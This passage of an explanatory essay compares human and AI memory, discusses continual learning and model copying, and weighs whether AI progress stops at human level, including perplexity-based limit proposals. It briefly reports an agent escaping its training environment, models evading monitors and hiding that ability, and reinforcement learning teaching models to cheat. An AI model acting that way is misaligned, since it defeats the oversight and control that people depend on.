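Someone who stored two bits a second for 16 hours a day would have almost three billion bits after 70 years. Landauer's methods all gave estimates on the order of a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. Merkle thinks the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

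A separate estimate for language alone is much smaller. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) adds up what an English-speaking adult has to know about sounds, words, meanings and grammar. Its best estimate is 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it for word meanings and less than a thousand bits for grammar. The total could be from 0.8 to 41 million bits, mainly because nobody knows how much information a word's meaning contains.

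Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives much larger estimates. Synapses vary in strength, and learning changes how strong they are. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied how precisely the brain sets these strengths by comparing pairs of synapses that connect the same two neurons in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so they ought to be equally strong. Size is a good guide to strength, and the two synapses in each of the 17 pairs were nearly identical in size, although the largest synapses in the tissue were 60 times the size of the smallest. This implies at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse, since $2^{4.7} \approx 26$.

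Textbooks commonly put the number of synapses in a human brain at 100 trillion. At 4.7 bits each, they could store 470 trillion bits, or 470,000 times Landauer's estimate. The count is very uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects published figures of 30 to 138 billion neurons per brain and 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, which imply between 15 trillion and 2,000 trillion synapses. Merkle adds that the brain is highly redundant, so the existence of a synapse doesn't show that it adds to our memory.

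### How much a model can memorise

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much each parameter can hold. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The amount that a model $\hat\theta$ has memorised about data $x$ is

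$$\text{mem}(x,\hat\theta) = H(x) - H(x \mid \hat\theta)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the data $x$, and $H(x \mid \hat\theta)$ is the length of the shortest description given the model $\hat\theta$. If a random sequence takes 1,000 bits to describe without the model but only 200 with it, the model has memorised 800 bits of the sequence.

Morris and colleagues gave each model more and more random data until the total it memorised stopped rising. The limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using twice as many bits to store each parameter only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn general patterns.

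At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could memorise 3.6 trillion bits, which is 3,600 times Landauer's figure for a person:

| What the estimate covers | Bits | Multiple of Landauer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| What an adult knows about a language | 12.5 million | 1/80 |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | 1 billion | 1 |
| A trillion parameters at 0.8 bits each | 0.8 trillion | 800 |
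| A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each | 3.6 trillion | 3,600 |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits each | 470 trillion | 470,000 |

The third row comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used a similar test on a different kind of random data and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure of 3.6 therefore depends on the set-up. It also comes from small models: the largest in Morris and colleagues' published table of random-data results has about 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a trillion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000.

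The estimates in the table measure different things, so even if every number were exact, they wouldn't show that a model has the memory of 3,600 people. Landauer estimated how much people do remember, which may be less than they could. He made this distinction himself in his reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The synapse estimate is how much the brain could hold if every synapse stored something different. The figure for models is the most they can memorize when there is nothing else to learn. A model trained on real text also needs its parameters for grammar, arithmetic and everything else it can do.

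A trillion-parameter model has anywhere from less than a hundredth of a person's memory to thousands of times as much, depending on how the two are compared. We would learn more by giving people and models the same material and the same test. Tests of factual knowledge come close to this, and models easily outscore people on them.

### Why models don't learn on the job

Models know a lot, but they learn very little from their own work. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it. OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. If a user spends an afternoon explaining how their company handles refunds, the model can use the explanation for as long as it stays in the context window. But the weights don't change, so the next conversation starts without it.

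*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes what would have to happen instead. Continual learning means getting better through experience while keeping the useful abilities one already has. At stage $n$, an AI agent has weights $\theta_n$ and a stored state $s_n$ outside the weights, such as a file of notes. It then has some experience $e_n$, and an update rule $U_n$ changes one or both:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

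People do something like both, since they can write a lesson down or practise it until it becomes a habit. In most commercial models, only $s$ changes.

Changing a model's weights after release is risky because each weight affects many abilities. Training a model on one company's refund policy may make it worse at French or at refusing dangerous requests, so the developer would have to test it again. The developer would also have to keep a separate version for every customer or prevent one customer's secrets from reaching another.

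When models learn by changing their weights, they also need far more data than people do. Morris and colleagues mention a model that learned from 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years, so the model learned from more than 10,000 times as many. Real children learn to speak after hearing far fewer than a billion.

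This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which learns about thousands of subjects in dozens of languages. People also learn from sight and touch, and start with a brain that evolution has prepared for learning. But it would be hard to explain a factor of 10,000 by these differences alone.

Models learn much faster from what is in their context window than from training. On the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes, calls this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to deal with new situations. So the same model can be far worse than people at learning during training and about as good as them during a game. After the game, the model loses what it learned unless something saves it.

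### Notes and other repairs

The simplest remedy is to let the model take notes. When a long task fills the context window, systems have usually replaced the earlier text with a summary. OpenAI points out that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted bug fix failed. In Codex, the company's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and search the earlier text for anything the notes missed.

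Newer models also make better use of notes. Anthropic let two models keep notes in files between attempts at the game Slay the Spire. The files improved Claude Fable 5's results three times as much as they improved the older Claude Opus 4.8's. Using notes well may be a skill that developers can train. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) finds that training on tasks with checkable answers can improve how agents use stored experience.

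Notes can also do harm. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026), which looks to human expertise for lessons about continual learning, cites a paper titled *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*. This is plausible because a model that keeps rewriting its own notes may repeat an early mistake or drop an important exception.

Some lessons are also hard to put into words. Sotala describes a fire lieutenant whose crew were spraying water on a kitchen fire. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and then the floor where they had been standing collapsed. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. It became clear only in a later interview that the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, because the real fire was in the basement. If he had written notes for his successor before that fire, he could hardly have included a rule he didn't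 know he was using.

Researchers are therefore also looking for safe ways to put experience into the weights. Several compare this with sleep, which seems to help the brain turn recent experiences into lasting memories. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites the paper *Language models need sleep*, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a method for retaining new knowledge. By late 2026 there were many such proposals, but the leading companies still said their models' knowledge ended at a fixed date.

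### Half a million workers from one training run

Unlike people, AI models can be copied. Each new accountant takes about 20 years to raise and educate. A trillion-parameter model that uses two bytes per parameter is a two-terabyte file, and a network connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer a copy with all the original's skills in under half an hour.

The number of copies a company can run depends on its hardware, and training a model takes so much hardware that the same machines can run a great many copies afterwards. Engineers use two rules of thumb to estimate this. Generating one token takes about $2N$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters, because the computer multiplies and adds once for each parameter. Training takes about $6N$ operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If training on $D$ tokens takes $T$ seconds,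 the hardware performs $6ND/T$ operations a second. If each copy then generates $r$ tokens a second, the number of copies is

$$\frac{6ND/T}{2Nr} = \frac{3D}{Tr}$$

The size of the model cancels out. Suppose a company trains on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, and each copy then writes 10 tokens a second:

$$\frac{3 \times 15 \times 10^{12}}{8.64 \times 10^{6} \times 10} \approx 520{,}000$$

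Ten tokens per second is about seven and a half words per second, nearly four times as fast as an advanced typist, and the copies can run without stopping to sleep.

The calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently when they generate text as they do in training, but when generating text they usually spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. It also leaves out the work of reading long documents, which may be most of what an agent does, and the later stage of training by trial and error, which would require more hardware or more time. If all this made the estimate ten times too high, there would still be 52,000 copies, as many as the staff of a very large company.

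Half a million copies are less useful than half a million different people would be, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose $n$ workers each estimate the cost of a bridge, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging those of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent workers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, half a million copies are worth slightly less than two independent people. This matters less when the copies divide up the work instead of checking each other. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of other agents, or even more than a thousand, on one piece of engineering work.

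Copying also changes what it would mean for AI to reach human level. If the company that trained the first model able to do an accountant's job kept its hardware, it could run tens or hundreds of thousands of copies at once. If a single copy ever matched one person, the copies together would already be far more capable than any individual.

### Whether memory is the missing piece

Weak memory may keep AI below human level. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories. Much of an experienced employee's value comes from unwritten knowledge of particular colleagues, customers and past failures. If AI memory is hard to improve, people could stay ahead for many years in jobs that depend on such knowledge, even if models keep improving at everything else.

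The same facts can support the opposite expectation. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that poor long-term memory and continuous learning may be holding AI back in a way that never hindered humans, and that something might "click" once developers fix them. It compares this with human evolution, in which brains grew gradually to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet at some point our ancestors became capable of things no other animal can do. Perhaps several abilities each had to be good enough before the combination worked.

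The two views agree about the present but differ about what happens after a repair. An example shows how both could be right. Suppose a worker learns $L$ units of useful knowledge each day and forgets a fraction $f$ of the total each night. The worker's knowledge then levels off at $L/f$.

| Worker | Learns per day | Forgets per night | Levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
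| AI that starts afresh every day | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| AI with fairly good notes | 10 | 1% | 1,000 |
| AI with a memory like a person's | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

The AI that starts afresh is far behind an experienced person, although it learns ten times as fast. If its memory were as good as a person's, it would overtake the experienced person after about 105 days and end up ten times as knowledgeable. Matching people in memory would therefore make it superior to them overall.

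In this example, better memory brings steady gains, and halving the forgetting doubles the final level. A sudden jump would require something more, such as knowledge that makes further learning faster. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares this with a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.99 new ones on average, but if each releases 1.01, there are about 21,000 times as many neutrons after a thousand rounds. Similarly, a small improvement in memory would make an enormous difference if the worker's daily gain were 0.5 percent of what it already knows. Its knowledge would shrink if it forgot 0.6 percent a night, but keep growing if it forgot 0.4 percent.

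Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know. They say there could be a dozen candidates for the missing piece, and that their case for danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump. The comparison with chimpanzees is also weak evidence that memory is the missing piece, since chimpanzees already have long-term memories and learn throughout their lives.

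The best evidence for a "click" comes from the games in ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra did far better with the set-up that preserved its reasoning between requests. The programmer Simon Willison notes that this set-up also cost less, $19,000 instead of $26,000, and that the model could reuse its earlier work. In these games, memory was most of what the model lacked. But the games last hours at most, and a player can see at once whether a move has worked.

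Many jobs don't provide such clear feedback, and memory helps much less without it. Sotala cites research by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants develop real expertise, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tend not to, however long they work. This is partly because they rarely find out clearly whether they were right. An AI making parole decisions would have the same difficulty, even if it remembered every one.

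Copies could make up for some of this by pooling what they learn. If 520,000 copies each worked for a day, they would gain more than 1,400 years of experience in total, and a method that put it all into one set of weights would let every copy benefit. Some of the experience would be repetitive, and nobody has shown how to combine so much of it safely. But the copies might see enough cases to notice patterns that no individual parole officer could, since an officer sees only a few hundred cases in a career.

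The models that Epoch AI tested also had trouble telling good work from bad. A better memory wouldn't necessarily fix that, and might even preserve their bad habits. Fully fixing memory would therefore probably make AI much better than people at work such as programming, where a test soon shows whether the result is right. People could stay ahead for longer in work such as running a school, where the results take years to appear and have many causes. So far, memory has improved in steps, through longer context windows, better notes and more skill at using them.

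## Whether AI progress would stop, or could be held, at human level

AI could stay near human level because developers can't take it further, or because they choose not to. The no-stop claim concerns only the first possibility. It is the claim that nothing about human level itself would make progress halt there, though progress could still halt there for other reasons. For example, if a war destroyed the world's chip factories next year, AI might stop improving when it was roughly as good as people at office work, but stopping at that level would be a coincidence.

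The main reasons to think AI progress might stop at human level, other than by coincidence, come from how developers train language models. The models learn from what people have written, and in much of their later training people judge which answers are good.

### Learning from human writing

A model that imitated human writing perfectly would write exactly as well as humans do, so we might expect models to improve quickly while they are worse than the people they learn from, then slow down as they catch up.

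Yudkowsky objected to this in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A chemist does an experiment and writes down the result, but a model predicting what the chemist wrote must work out the result without doing the experiment. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product, followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, which is far harder than multiplying.

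Predicting text perfectly would require superhuman ability, such as foreseeing the results of experiments that the text reports. But no model predicts perfectly, and a model can get much better at predicting ordinary text without learning to foresee those results. So learning to imitate human text doesn't in principle limit a model to human level, but training on text alone might still never produce a better chemist than the best human.

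An imitator can also surpass the people it imitates if their mistakes cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose the move it rated most probable. Suppose each of 101 players has a 60 percent chance of finding the better of two moves, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will find the better move about 98 percent of the time, and a model that has learned how often players choose each move can match the majority by choosing the most common one. This method fails if most players make the same mistake, and it can't find a strong move that none of them would consider.

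When imitating people limits a system, developers can go further by training it another way. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared two networks of the same design. They trained one to predict the moves of strong human players and the other only by having it play against itself. The first was better at predicting human moves, but the second was beating it within 24 hours.

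Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who has won. Training on tasks with checkable answers lets language models go beyond imitation in a similar way, since a program can reward a correct proof even if no human has written one like it.

### Graders, bottlenecks and brains

When no program can grade a model's work, people often do, and the model learns to produce what they approve of. A grader doesn't have to be able to do the work, just as someone who can't cook can still tell a good meal from a bad one. So human grading could limit a model to the best work people can recognise, which may be well above the best they can produce. But if two legal arguments both look flawless to every grader, training can't favour the better one. It may even favour an argument with a hidden mistake over one that admits a doubt.

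Another reason to expect slower progress is that research tends to get harder. Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because companies hired more researchers. AI companies may similarly need ever more computing power, money and experiments for each improvement, and they could eventually run out. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will improve at the present rate forever, but it doesn't suggest that progress will slow at human level rather than far above it.

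There is also little reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and our ancestors had to find the food to power it. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Evolution also didn't select for maximum intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that we are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", since any less intelligent ancestor that could have started one would have done so first. This is good evidence that intelligence above the human level is possible, but not that today's methods can reach it.

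### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether human writing and human graders hold AI back, because a computer can check proofs. When a proof is written in the language Lean, a program checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so a model can learn from proofs that no human has read.

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. At least three are of the kind that could win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing that ordinary subscribers use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Lean, a proof-checking program,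 has checked complete proofs for 42 percent of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14, which isn't unusual in research mathematics.

About 235 full solutions to 4,000 problems is a success rate of 6 percent. That rate would be unacceptable in bridge building, but in mathematics a failed attempt wastes only computing time as long as something reliable rejects it.

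Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no choices, can all be true at once. With 100 choices, there are $2^{100}$ combinations. The best known methods avoided trying them all, but their worst-case time still grew by about 30 percent with each extra choice. According to the hypothesis, exponential growth was unavoidable, and for some constant $c > 0$ no method could solve every problem with $n$ choices in fewer than about $2^{cn}$ steps. OpenAI released its AI's refutation on 26 October, along with a proof in Lean. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) described Anthropic's own refutation, whose central method an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann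 hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

The refutation is particularly strong evidence that learning by imitating people doesn't limit AI to their level. Researchers had proved many results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a model that only repeated what experts write would have been more likely to give the wrong answer. Together, these results suggest that AI can surpass the best people in a subject it first learned from them. They don't show that it can solve every problem, and whether P equals NP, a more famous question about the limits of computing, remains open.

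Even in mathematics, a program can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting, and people had already recognised the 4,000 problems as worth solving. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of research. He also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding to AI, which would require AI to be good at choosing what to do with an idea.

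Outside mathematics and programming, the evidence is more mixed. Models still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for employees, but METR has found them getting better at designing tests of AI, a task no program can mark reliably. Relying on people's judgement may therefore slow AI progress in these areas, but it hasn't stopped it so far.

### Chain reactions and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* that AI progress could suddenly take off instead of stopping. They compare AI progress in general, not only better memory, to a nuclear chain reaction. Adding uranium to a pile smoothly raises the number of new neutrons that each neutron releases, but the reaction grows only once that number passes one. The neutrons are the same above and below that threshold, so a small change of a familiar kind can have an enormous effect.

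Yudkowsky and Soares think our ancestors crossed a threshold in what they could do as their brains gradually grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra part for engineering that would explain the difference in ability. They infer that AI can probably cross such a threshold too, and that nobody knows where it is.

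One objection is that AI progress has looked smooth. The length of task that AI can complete has risen along a fairly steady exponential curve for years, and people have had time to see each advance coming. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that smooth progress can still have abrupt results. They compare someone who waits for AI to be slightly better than people at everything to an observer who sees early humans make fire and asks to be woken when they are halfway to the moon.

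The reply is right that a smooth measure doesn't rule out a threshold, but it gives no evidence that one lies ahead. Its own figures for model size count slightly against one. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. If making a brain three or four times larger could cause a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human, we might have expected several such leaps in those four years. GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-2, but researchers could follow the improvement from model to model.

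Humans also needed centuries of accumulated knowledge to reach the moon, and language models have had access to that knowledge from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may therefore not be thresholds for AI, even if they were for humans.

AI progress has sped up as it approaches human level, though nowhere near explosively. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the rate changing in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. The change seems to come from reasoning models, which write out their working. These models brought a single jump in performance and have since improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

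### When AI does the research

A chain reaction is most plausible in AI research, where AI could help to build better AI. Suppose one round of improvements makes researchers productive enough to achieve another round $r$ times as large, and so on. Measured in units of the first round, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is below one, the total never exceeds $1/(1-r)$. Feedback eventually doubles the original improvement if $r$ is 0.5, and multiplies it by ten if $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is one or more, the total has no limit. Better AI raises $r$ by speeding up research, but $r$ falls as each further improvement gets harder to find.

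The eventual outcome is hard to predict from the early rounds. After five rounds, the total is 4.1 if $r$ is 0.9 and 6.1 if it is 1.1, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After 50 rounds, the totals are 9.9 and 1,164. $r$ would also change over time, and a shortage of chips could bring it below one.

AI's share of AI research and development is rising quickly. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Infobae (2026), citing a securities filing, reports in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third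 quarter as in 2024. At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 days for every day worked by a person, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. The agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

These figures measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Anthropic's engineers contribute 45 times as much code as before, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that even this estimate is for well-specified tasks. Amdahl's law explains how code output can grow so much faster than progress, since the work AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly but didn't help with the rest, the research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast.

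A doubling in speed could come from a feedback loop that will soon run out, or from the early stage of one that won't. In either case, there is little reason to expect progress to halt at human level. Once AI can do a researcher's whole job, a company can run thousands of copies at high speed, so research is more likely to speed up than to stop. People would no longer be the slowest part of the process, and only a shortage of something else, such as computing power, would prevent faster progress.

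### OpenAI's plan for a human-level researcher

If progress won't stop at human level by itself, developers could try to hold it there. OpenAI made human level a goal in July 2023, when it announced a team to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI do what people intend. OpenAI planned to run the automated researcher on a huge amount of computing power to work out how to control much more intelligent systems. The company gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, but the team broke up in May 2024 after both its leaders resigned.

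The idea of a human-level AI alignment researcher was attractive because people might still be able to check its work. But AI's abilities are so uneven that a model able to do alignment research as well as a person would probably be far better than people at programming, and perhaps at finding security flaws. People therefore couldn't count on being able to supervise it as they would a colleague.

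### The proposal to limit AI relative to people

By November 2026, OpenAI had moved from proposing to aim for human level to proposing limits on how far AI goes beyond it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

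Altman and Brockman would want limits even if alignment succeeded. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If an obedient machine gives its owners a plan they can't understand, they can only reject the plan or trust it blindly. If they always trust such plans, they are no longer making the decisions in any useful sense.

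For comparing models, they suggest a measure called perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. A model reads a text one token at a time and, before each token, gives a probability to every possible next token. If the text has $N$ tokens and the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that really came at position $i$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

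Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of the perplexity instead, here about 1.39, and call it log-perplexity or loss.

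Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, and that later methods mostly harness that intelligence. He treats prediction as equivalent to compression. A computer needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a token that a model gave probability $p$, so less probable tokens take more space. A model that understands a subject predicts text about it better, so the text can be stored in fewer bits.

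OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These must be logarithms, since perplexity can't be less than 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Most of the fall is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the scores and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the sudden change could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested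 on only a small amount of text.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but unlike IQ, perplexity isn't defined relative to human performance. People can be tested on the same prediction task, but models passed them long ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked people to guess the next token and, in a second experiment, to judge which of two tokens was more likely. People did worse than even small language models on both accuracy and perplexity. One of the models that beat them was Ada, a small version of GPT-3 that could barely hold a conversation.

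So we can infer almost nothing about human level on other tasks from human level on this measure. People rarely practise guessing the next word of a stranger's text, and they don't need to be good at it to run a business. A limit based on perplexity would have to be at a score far better than any person's, and whoever set it would have to decide by some other means which score was too good. When Pachocki published the scores, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. Companies could learn from past models that a certain score went with skill at hacking, for instance, but not which abilities would appear when perplexity next fell.

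### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them.

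The most important drawback is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. oaoage also gives Kaplan's figures for four of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
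| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable by 12 points. Mowshowitz similarly notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have concluded that the models had hardly improved.

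Kaplan's second drawback is that companies can change the number by adjusting the training or the format of the test. Even the way a company divides text into tokens changes it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5, though neither model is better. Each company also tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

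A low perplexity doesn't guarantee correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model of a certain kind predicts some text confidently and correctly, there is another text on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. The paper also shows that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. For example, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6 never picks the right token, but its perplexity is 2.5. A second model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.00001 the tenth time. It is right 90 percent of the time but has a worse perplexity, about 3.2, because the formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Real models rarely differ this much, and better predictors have usually been more capable.

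The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because a company that had reached the limit could still use it to make its models more capable without breaking the agreement. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning could be more dangerous. This seems plausible, because a model that learns from rewards may learn to cheat whenever cheating scores well.

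Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to include measures of overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but they are harder to measure, since a model that is good at evading monitors might hide that ability.

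### What a limit relative to people would need

There is no general unit of intelligence, so a rule that AI may be at most twice as intelligent as a person would mean nothing. A rule that AI may not surpass people at anything would be clear, but pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic decades ago. A workable limit would have to name particular abilities, the people to compare AI with, and the conditions of the test. For example, companies might agree not to release a model that can find more security flaws in a given set of programs in a week than a team of ten leading experts can. This limit would still allow models to become much better at chess or chemistry, so the companies would need separate limits for any other ability that worried them.

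Human ability is also an awkward standard because people use AI. Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as human abilities grow. If an expert's ability includes what the expert can do with the latest model, each new model raises the standard and makes room for a more capable one, so the limit would never hold AI back for long. Testing people without AI would avoid this, but the resulting limit may be stricter than necessary, since AI tools could also help people supervise other AI.

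Holding AI at human level would also require limits on speed and the number of copies. A model only as good as an average programmer could still overwhelm human supervisors if half a million copies worked day and night, and testing a single copy wouldn't reveal this. A model's set-up also affects how well it performs, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so a model could be under the limit when a company released it and over it a month later, after users had found a better way to run it. Inspectors would have to leave a margin for such improvements without knowing how large they would be.

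The limit would also have to apply before a dangerous model existed, or at least before it had access to anything important. Perplexity's main advantage is that a company can track it throughout the first stage of training and stop early, whereas many tests of ability are informative only when the model is finished. Perplexity can't show how the model compares with people, but a company could use it to decide when to pause and run more direct tests.

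Finally, somebody has to enforce the limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't give a number for the first limit, or say who would check that companies obey it and what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was being trained, and says the pause had "a real competitive cost". A company that expects its rivals to carry on will be reluctant to pause often. Outside inspectors could make the agreement easier to trust by testing every company's models on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. That would make the scores comparable, but the inspectors would still need access to the finished models to find out what reinforcement learning had added.

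## What forecasts of human-level AI measure

A forecast of human-level AI, like an agreement to limit AI relative to people, has to specify the people, the tasks and the test conditions. Forecasters have specified these so differently that their dates often refer to different events.

### Three events that surveys ask about

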